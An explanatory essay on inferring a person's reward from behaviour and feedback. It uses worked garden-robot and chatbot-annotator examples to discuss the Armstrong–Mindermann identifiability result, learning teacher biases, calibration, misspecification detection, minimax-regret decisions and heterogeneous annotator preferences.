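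The robot can't guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously either. Suppose it must choose between two routes, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to the teacher. If it always takes the same route, that route may be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the largest possible expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, in general, no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible one.

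### Why simple explanations do not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Suppose the shortest program that produces the teacher's habits is 10,000 bits long. Any compatible pair, together with a short piece of code that applies the planner to the reward, is also a program that produces her habits, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. We can build each degenerate pair by adding a few lines to the program for her habits. For the perfect maximiser, we add a rule that gives a reward of 1 to any action matching the program's output, and a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore always at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair.

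Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If "she likes flowers and usually protects them" is a good explanation of a teacher's behavior, "she hates flowers and usually fails to destroy them" is an explanation of about the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is a conjecture that an explanation people would find sensible is longer than the degenerate ones. They note that a sensible planner has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation must include that pattern and also classify it as a mistake. An explanation that treats the person as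 a perfect maximiser needs no such classification, because she never makes a mistake according to the reward it assigns her.

### What each reply assumes

The conjecture is the easiest step to dispute. A sensible explanation may be long, but so is any program that reproduces a person's habits. If a person's brain contains something like a reward and a planner, describing them might be the shortest way to produce that person's behaviour. This objection assumes that minds divide neatly into these two parts. It also doesn't rule out the opposite reward, because the descriptions of the two rewards differ in length by only a few bits, and which is shorter can depend on the programming language.

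Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a law that lists every event could "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists successfully prefer simple laws. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the paper, answers that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. Rewards are different because the robot acts on them, protecting the flower bed for the perfect maximiser and driving across it for the perfect minimiser.

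One could also count a program's running time. The perfect maximiser would then look worse, because it has to compute what she would do separately for each action it considers. But the explanation with no reward runs as fast as her habits do, so counting running time doesn't rule it out. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs in their pure form. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one can mix them, for instance by using one pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

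Another approach is to look inside the agent. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing. If her program estimates her chances from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants him to win. We can tell these motives apart this way only if we know what the parts of her program represent. The same problem would arise with a brain. In an online discussion with Stuart Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of a brain would help without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

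We could instead ask the teacher which of her choices were mistakes. This assumes that her answers are stable, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

Yet people judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. This makes the theorem less discouraging for builders than it sounds. It rules out learning without assumptions, but a fairly weak assumption, such as that the teacher usually does better than chance by her own reward, is enough to exclude the perfect minimiser.

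### Learning the teacher's biases

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a teacher's biases can be learned under such weak assumptions. It represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The network is structured like value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, but its details can adapt to the teacher.

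They assumed in both settings that the teacher plans in the same way in similar environments. In one setting, the learner also knows her reward in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then freezes it and adjusts the reward in each remaining task until the network reproduces her behaviour. In the other setting, the learner knows none of her rewards but assumes that she is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

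The teachers were simulated agents moving through random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or penalty. Some were overconfident about where their moves would take them, some planned only a short way ahead, and some gave in to a small reward near their route. Each type also had a noisy version. The learner received 8,000 demonstrated policies, 7,000 of them with known rewards in the first setting. The table shows how much of the maximum reward the learner earned by planning optimally with its inferred rewards.

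| Teacher | Network assumes optimal teacher | Network assumes Boltzmann teacher | Network learns biases, some rewards known | Network learns biases, no rewards known | Exact planner assumes optimal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
| Easily tempted | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
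| Easily tempted and noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

When every method used the network, learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average. But the network plans only approximately, which lowered the reward considerably. With an optimal teacher, an exact planner earned 98.1%, while the methods that learnt biases earned between 86% and 89%. The exact planner also did very well with teachers who were biased but not noisy, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. In this task the learner mostly needs to find the best square, and a biased teacher who reaches that square still shows the learner where it is.

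Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the teacher's biases. Their average results favor learning more than this conclusion suggests, because the exact planner failed badly with some noisy teachers. A fairer comparison would have used an exact planner that allowed for noise, but they did not report one. A builder who knows only that the teacher makes random mistakes might do better with such a planner than with thousands of extra demonstrations.

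The network's starting point mattered most. Without the initial training on an optimal planner, the learner that knew no rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet when the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of an optimal teacher's actions, compared with 64% for the version with initial training. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since a flexible planner can fit the behaviour even when the inferred reward is almost meaningless.

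The assumption that the teacher plans the same way in every task is also strong. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they use rules of thumb suited to each. A person who is overconfident about driving may be cautious about money.

### Calibrating on tasks with a known reward

A builder can use known rewards to model the teacher without a neural network. In calibration, the teacher performs some tasks whose reward the builder knows, such as a game that pays her for each point, so any departure from optimal play must come from how she chooses. The builder estimates the model from these tasks, then keeps it fixed while inferring her reward in other tasks.

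Suppose the garden robot can again reach its destination by a path or through the gate that is open half the time, which takes 2 or 10 minutes, an average of 6. The builder asks the teacher to get the robot there as fast as possible on average, and varies the length of the path. She chooses the gate whenever the path takes more than 4 minutes. She therefore acts as if the gate were open three quarters of the time, since

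0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.

The builder now wants to know how much the teacher minds the noise that the robot makes near the gate. The teacher sends the robot along a 5-minute path instead of the gate route. A teacher with accurate beliefs would do this even if she didn't mind the noise, so the builder would learn nothing about her dislike of it. But this teacher expects the gate route to take 4 minutes, so her choice shows that avoiding the noise is worth at least one minute to her.

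Chan, Critch and Dragan make a similar point in *Human irrationality*. In one of their simulated environments, a rational teacher always moves away from a hole, whatever lies beyond it. An optimistic teacher takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the learner where that reward is. A bias can therefore reveal more than perfect rationality would, provided the learner knows about the bias.

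Calibration can still identify the wrong bias. The teacher would switch at the same path length if she had the odds right but thought the robot took 6 minutes instead of 10 when the gate was closed, because half of 2 plus half of 6 is also 4. To separate the two explanations, the builder has to vary the odds and the delay as well as the path length. Calibration also assumes that the builder knows the teacher's reward. If she cares about the noise during the calibration task, the builder will mistake part of her reward for a bias.

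For chatbots, a company could give annotators pairs of answers, one of which contains a planted factual error. Their choices would show how reliably they spot errors, but not how reliably they judge tone, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, knowing the rewards of 7,000 tasks raised the average result by only about three percentage points over assuming that the teacher was nearly optimal. They suspect that the method assuming near-optimality benefited from its initial training on optimal planning, which the other method did not have.

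### Data that no reward explains

Calibration needs special tasks, but ordinary data sometimes show that the model of the teacher is wrong. The company's data could not show this about its Bradley–Terry model, because with only two answers, some reward difference fits any result. A third answer makes a test possible, because under the model the reward difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C.

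Suppose the 70% of annotators who prefer A to B by 1 also prefer B to C by 1, while the 30% who prefer B to A by 4 find A and C equally good. A then wins 51.7% of its comparisons with B, and B wins 80.6% of its comparisons with C. If there were only one annotator, A would have to win 81.7% of its comparisons with C, but it wins 76.7%. This gap is statistically significant after about 650 comparisons of each pair. More data can therefore expose a false model if it covers different pairs, whereas repeating one comparison would only make the model look more certain.

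A poor fit is evidence against a model, but the test doesn't show the company which assumption has failed. A false model can also fit well, so a good fit is only weak evidence for a model. All three degenerate explanations of the flower bed trips, for example, fit perfectly.

Robots need to make such checks while they learn. Andreea Bobu and colleagues give an example in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). A person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to keep further away from her, but the robot's reward model has no feature for its distance from people. The push also lowers the arm, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants it closer to the table and moves it there from then on.

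Their robot first estimates how well its known features explain the push. Someone who wanted the arm lower would have pushed it down, so a preference about height poorly explains a mostly sideways push, and the robot learns little or nothing from it. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu and colleagues extend the idea to demonstrations. They point out that even a learner that tracks its uncertainty usually tracks only which of its possible rewards is right, not whether any of them is.

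The learner can build in this further question by estimating β together with the reward. If no reward explains the teacher's actions well, the best estimate of β is low, and the learner treats the actions as mostly noise. This stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still hasn't learnt to keep away from her. It also can't tell whether the teacher is careless and needs more time, or is careful but has a concern missing from the robot's features, in which case the robot needs a better list of features.

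### Finding out what the teacher neglected

A teacher may care about a feature on the robot's list but not show it in her demonstrations because she was concentrating on something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry coffee. She keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at a different distance each time, so the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

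They give each feature its own rationality parameter, so that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + … + β_k w_k φ_k),

where φᵢ is the value of a feature and wᵢ is its weight in her reward. If βᵢ is zero, she neglected the feature, and if wᵢ is zero, she doesn't care about it. As with a single unknown β, more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two.

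The robot can detect that one of them is close to zero, because the feature then varies more between demonstrations. To find out how much variation is normal, Merker and colleagues simulate teachers who attend to different sets of features. Suppose that in ten demonstrations the variance of the garden robot's distance from a pond is typically 1 if the teacher attends to the pond and 4 if she doesn't, and that the robot observes a variance of 2.5. The chi-squared distribution approximately fits the simulated variances, and under it a variance of 2.5 is about nine times as likely if she neglected the pond as if she attended to it. If both explanations were equally likely at first, the robot is now 90% sure that she neglected it.

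A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about in the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that account for them. When it learns from these, it assumes a high β for the named features and a low β for the others. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse. Telling the teacher what to attend to thus removes part of the uncertainty about her.

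In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues also tested the requests on 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. They scored each learnt reward by taking the movements it ranked highest and measuring their true reward as a fraction of the range between the best and worst movements. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature, but fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed people its current behaviour.

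The gain depended on the assumption about attention as well as on the new demonstrations. When the learner gave all demonstrations equal weight, naming the feature led to a fall of 0.017. When it applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. People did vary more on the features that the robot had not named, which is some evidence that the assumption was true of them. However, the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the diagnosis. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it to the other methods.

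### Asking about the neglected features

Giving more demonstrations is more work for a teacher who has already found the task difficult. In a second paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore use the same diagnosis to choose comparisons, by turning it into a prior over the feature weights. The prior keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about the features the teacher attended to, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and holds those of irrelevant features close to zero. When the robot then chooses questions by information gain, it shows her movements that differ mainly in the neglected features.

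A standard learner starts from everything the demonstrations seem to show, including the misleading part, and has to use its first questions to correct that part. Merker and colleagues compared it with a learner using the new prior, in simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove or coffee near a laptop. Across 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the learner with the new prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

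The method does harm when the diagnosis is wrong. If the robot classifies a feature as neglected when the teacher demonstrated it well, the prior discards good data and resets the feature's weight to zero. In the coffee task, this happened with the height above the table. The robot then started with a worse reward than a robot with the correct diagnosis and needed several answers to relearn the weight.

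The robot can also tell the teacher which features to focus on when she answers. Merker and colleagues tested this on another 12 people. After ten comparisons in each task, both the new prior and the instruction significantly improved the learnt reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. People also found the questions easier to answer with the instruction. The comparisons were much less physically demanding than the demonstrations in the earlier study, though the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant. The robot was given the correct diagnosis throughout so, as before, the study did not show how well the diagnosis works on real people.

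In longer simulations, the instruction eventually made learning worse. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, the learnt reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Her answers showed how she felt about the neglected feature, but not how much it mattered to her compared with the others. Suppose her true weights are 0.8 for avoiding flowers and 0.6 for avoiding the pond. The robot has learnt the weight for flowers and asks only about the pond. Each answer confirms that she wants to avoid the pond, so its estimated weight may rise to 0.9. The method limits the total length of the weight vector to 1, which leaves at most √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, for flowers. The robot then gives the pond more weight than the flowers, although she wants the opposite.

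One participant in the second study noticed the same gap and wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The robot could widen the instruction to cover more features as it learns, until the teacher is again weighing all of them at once. Merker and colleagues have not yet worked out when to do this, or whether people would find the questions harder if the instructions changed halfway through.

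## Choosing between more feedback and stronger assumptions

Testing the teacher model takes up the teacher's time, and so does collecting more feedback. Neither is worth doing if the robot would act the same way whatever the answers were. A builder can avoid wasted effort by working in this order:

1. Name the decision that the reward has to support, and estimate what a wrong choice would cost.
2. Compute the consistent set under the weakest teacher model that is believable.
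3. Stop if every reward in the set leads to the same decision.
4. If the rewards disagree, find out whether the cause is sampling or identification, by imagining unlimited data of the same kind.
5. Compare the price of more of the same data, a new kind of data, calibration and a stronger assumption with the loss from deciding now.

Researchers commonly skip the first three steps. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes them as adding feedback or assumptions until the set contains almost nothing but the true reward. The paper objects that more feedback may not be available and that the added assumptions may be too strong. Skalse and colleagues instead follow Manski in describing the ambiguity that remains under given assumptions, so that practitioners can check whether it matters for their application.

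### Is a detour of 0.7 minutes worth taking?

The garden robot's teacher preferred route A, round the flower bed, to route B, across it, in 73 of 100 comparisons. Repairs now add 0.7 minutes to route A, and the robot has to decide whether to keep using it. The builder believes the Bradley–Terry model but knows only that β lies between 0.5 and 2. The teacher's net gain from going round, in minutes per trip, is

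0.9946/β − 0.7.

The gain is 1.29 if β = 0.5, 0.29 if β = 1, and −0.20 if β = 2. It changes sign at β = 0.9946/0.7, or about 1.42. Because the gain is positive under some rewards in the consistent set and negative under others, the builder can't stop at the third step.

The main problem is identification, because even unlimited comparisons of A and B would only confirm the 73% and would not narrow the range from −0.20 to 1.29. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Even if the builder knew that β = 1, the 95% interval after 100 comparisons would run from −0.15 to 0.74, and excluding zero would take about 225 comparisons. A builder who didn't know β still couldn't exclude zero with that many.

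### What each remedy would cost

The builder can calibrate β, as suggested earlier, by asking the teacher about two routes that differ only in how long they take. If the difference is half a minute, she picks the faster route with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5β)), which is 62% if β = 1 and 73% if β = 2. The number of comparisons n that separates these rates, with a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, satisfies

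√n = (1.96 × √(0.622 × 0.378) + 0.84 × √(0.731 × 0.269)) / (0.731 − 0.622).

This gives √n ≈ 12.2, so n is about 150. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. If the builder can find routes that differ by a minute and a half, the predicted rates are 82% and 95%, and about 50 comparisons are enough.

The builder could also ask about the decision itself, by showing her route A with the detour next to route B. If the 73% is exact, she should choose the detour 57% of the time if β = 1 and 40% of the time if β = 2. About 65 answers would distinguish these rates with the same power. Unlike the half-minute question, this one doesn't require her to be equally reliable about flowers and time. However, her answers settle only this detour. If the next repairs add 1.2 minutes, the builder has to ask again, whereas an estimate of β would cover both detours.

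A source of information can be valuable even if it leaves a wide range of possible values. Manski gives an example with three doctors. Considered separately, their records put patients' probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three ranges, which means it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The two wider ranges give this result without the narrowest. Similarly, evidence that β lies between 0.4 and 1.4 would settle the robot's choice, but evidence for the equally wide range from 1 to 2 would not.

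Manski, drawing on work with Tetenov, objects that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason for the conventional error rates used in the calculation and does not account for the size of the loss from each error. With 150 half-minute questions, a conventional test abandons β = 1 only if the teacher picks the faster route at least 106 times. If β is 2, the robot then keeps going round by mistake about one time in five, for an expected loss of roughly 0.04 minutes per trip. Lowering the threshold to 103 makes the robot more likely to switch by mistake when β is 1, but it keeps the expected loss to about 0.02 minutes per trip whether β is 1 or 2.

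### When assuming β = 1 is reasonable

If we assume β = 1, the robot goes round the bed and the teacher spends no time answering questions. If β is really 2, this route loses 0.20 minutes per trip. Suppose each comparison takes her ten seconds, and she values a minute of her own time as much as a minute of delay. The 150 half-minute questions then take 25 minutes, as much time as the mistake would lose over about 125 trips. The 65 questions about the detour take 11 minutes, equal to the delay over about 53 trips. If the repairs will last two weeks and the robot makes the trip once a day, asking either set of questions takes more time than the most it could save.

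The assumption is also reasonable if the builder has other evidence that β is below 1.42, because every value below that leads to the same choice. This evidence could come from earlier calibration with the same teacher on similar routes. Reward here is measured in minutes, so setting β to 1 is a claim about how often this teacher makes mistakes, and other researchers' usual choice of 1 is not evidence for it.

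### Reporting conclusions under successively stronger assumptions

Manski observes that, even without new data, strong enough assumptions can always produce certainty. A report that gives only the final number therefore doesn't show how much of it came from the data. Manski first works out what can be learned from the data under weak, highly credible assumptions, then adds stronger ones and shows what each contributes. The table does this for the detour, supposing that the teacher would choose A over B 73% of the time however often the builder asked.

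| Assumption | Net gain from going round (minutes) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any value | Open |
| She picks the better route more often than not | Above −0.70 | Open |
| Bradley–Terry model, β between 0.5 and 2 | −0.20 to 1.29 | Open |
| Bradley–Terry model, β between 0.75 and 1.33 | 0.05 to 0.63 | Go round |
| Bradley–Terry model, β = 1 | 0.29 | Go round |

The last assumption produces a single number but doesn't change the decision, so the builder doesn't need to defend it. Someone who finds β = 1 arbitrary can still agree to go round if they accept the row above. Manski argues that weak assumptions create this kind of common ground among people who disagree about stronger ones. The table also shows that a dispute would matter if someone thought the teacher might be very careful, with a β of 1.8. The half-minute question would help resolve that dispute.

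### Acting well across the whole consistent set

A builder who can neither collect more data nor believe a stronger assumption still has to choose a route. One way is to choose the route whose largest possible regret is smaller. If the robot goes round, the teacher loses at most 0.20 minutes, when β = 2. If it crosses, she loses up to 1.29 minutes, when β = 0.5. The builder would therefore send the robot round, without having to claim which β is right. Manski recommends this criterion for choosing medical treatments. With Sanstad and DeCanio, he has also applied it to climate policy, where researchers can't identify the best of dozens of models from past climate data.

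Lazzati and Metelli extend the idea to any use of a learnt reward. Their method chooses the output that minimizes the largest loss over the consistent set. That worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the task. If it is too large, the builder must collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. When the task is to estimate how strongly someone prefers one option, the best output is the midpoint of the possible values, and the largest error is half their range. For the detour, this gives an estimate of 0.54 minutes with an error of at most 0.75 minutes.

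In one example, a simulated person named Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road, and the learner must estimate how much more she likes a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The method estimates 0.2, which minimizes the worst-case error at 0.82. The true value is 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback, as most existing methods do, could lead to an error of 1.64. The range still includes zero, so the learner can't be sure which policy Alice prefers.

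### Planning for the worst reward

A robot can also plan for the worst reward in the set directly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this to reward functions that engineers write by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. The assumed probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour it produces in training).

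In one example, an engineer writing a robot's reward expects it to encounter only dirt and grass, and forgets about lava. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour in training, so both remain possible. The robot samples rewards from the resulting distribution and looks for a route that does well under the worst of them. In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test environment, this robot drove into lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings, though the problem was much harder when the engineer had defined the reward through a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains.

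The robot can plan for the worst case over the whole trip or at each step separately. Planning step by step is more pessimistic, since a different reward can be the worst at each step, but it worked better in their tests. They suggest this is because the robot has only a limited sample of rewards, and planning for the worst case over a whole trip requires a single sampled reward to be suitably pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

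This kind of planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change what the engineer wants but can change which reward looks worst. In the detour example, if crossing the bed counts as zero, going round is worth between −0.20 and 1.29, so its worst case is negative and the robot crosses. If going round counts as zero, crossing is worth between −1.29 and 0.20, so the robot goes round. In each case, the robot leaves the reference route only if every remaining reward favours the other one. Minimising the largest regret needs no reference point because it compares the two routes with each other under each reward.

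A robot that plans for the worst reward avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key next step, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines the same cautious planning with active learning. Cautious planning also still needs a believable teacher model. If the teacher's β is really 5, going round loses 0.50 minutes per trip, more than the supposed maximum of 0.20.

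### Averaging over the set

A less cautious robot would minimise its average regret instead. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this is the same as planning with the average of the remaining rewards. If the garden robot considers β equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, going round gains 0.46 minutes on average.

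The average depends on how much weight each reward receives. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards with values between −1 and 1 can still make some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They correct this by changing which rewards the average includes, so that every policy the teacher might demonstrate starts with the same weight.

For an optimal teacher, the resulting average amounts to a reward of 1 for each action she takes in the states she visits and 0 for the other actions there. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is the logarithm of the probability of each action. Both are empty explanations, because a reward of the same form would fit anyone's behaviour. They give a good policy in the original environment if the teacher model is true, but in a new environment the robot mostly tries to repeat the teacher's actions. Averaging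 without further information therefore defeats much of the purpose of learning a reward.

### When annotators disagree

Both remedies have serious drawbacks for the company whose annotators disagree about two chatbot answers. A won 51.7% of the comparisons, although B was better on average by 0.5. Suppose the company no longer assumes that all annotators are alike, but only that each follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and prefers neither answer by more than 5. Even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, A's average advantage could then be anywhere between −0.92 and 1.20. At the lower end, 40% of annotators prefer B by 5 and the rest prefer A by 1.76. Minimising the largest possible regret would select A, which is the wrong answer here, but would limit the loss to 0.92.

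Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that when there are at least two types of annotator, anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine even which answers have the higher average reward. A model trained as if all annotators were one person ranks answers by their Borda count, which depends on the alternatives shown. To see how often this matters, the researchers estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Showing some alternatives more often than others could change the ranking in 306 of the questions, and the top answer in 136.

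The company could begin by recording when the same person has given two answers. This reveals how much people differ, and Shirali and colleagues use it to correct direct preference optimisation. If m is the average advantage of A and V is its variance across people, the corrected prediction is

P(A over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where σ is the logistic function and σ″ its second derivative. In a small simulation, the correction moved the trained policy closer to the best one. But it is only an approximation, and the company's annotators disagree too strongly for it. With V estimated as the method prescribes, values of −2.0, 0.12 and 1.9 for m all reproduce the 51.7%, and none is close to the true −0.5.

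With much more information, the company can learn the right policy. Shirali and colleagues consider data in which one person of every type judges each pair of answers, and the learner keeps only the pairs on which everyone agrees. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1,

ln(P(all choose A) / P(all choose B)) = sum of everyone's advantage for A.

Dividing by the number of people gives the average the company wants, but people rarely all agree. A panel that matches the company's annotators, with seven people who prefer A by 1 and three who prefer B by 4, would be unanimous about once in 10,000 attempts.

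Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of annotator, any objective that trains the policy directly and is guaranteed to find the best policy given enough data must ignore every pair on which people disagree. The company therefore can't get this guarantee from this kind of training unless it discards the other panels.

The researchers tested the unanimous approach by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, with three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, short or medium-length texts. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% with direct training, and from 89.6% to 93.9% with a separate reward model. These figures don't account for the cost of collecting the feedback. The researchers asked the simulated annotators about each pair repeatedly until all three agreed, and human annotators would want to be paid for every round.

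The company can remove the conflict by giving up direct training. It can instead fit a separate reward model for each type of annotator, average the models' scores and use the result to relabel its comparisons. This method uses the disagreements and still finds the right policy with enough data, but the company must train and store several models and know each annotator's type. If it doesn't know the types, it can give annotators questionnaires, or make further assumptions and try to infer the types from anonymous answers.
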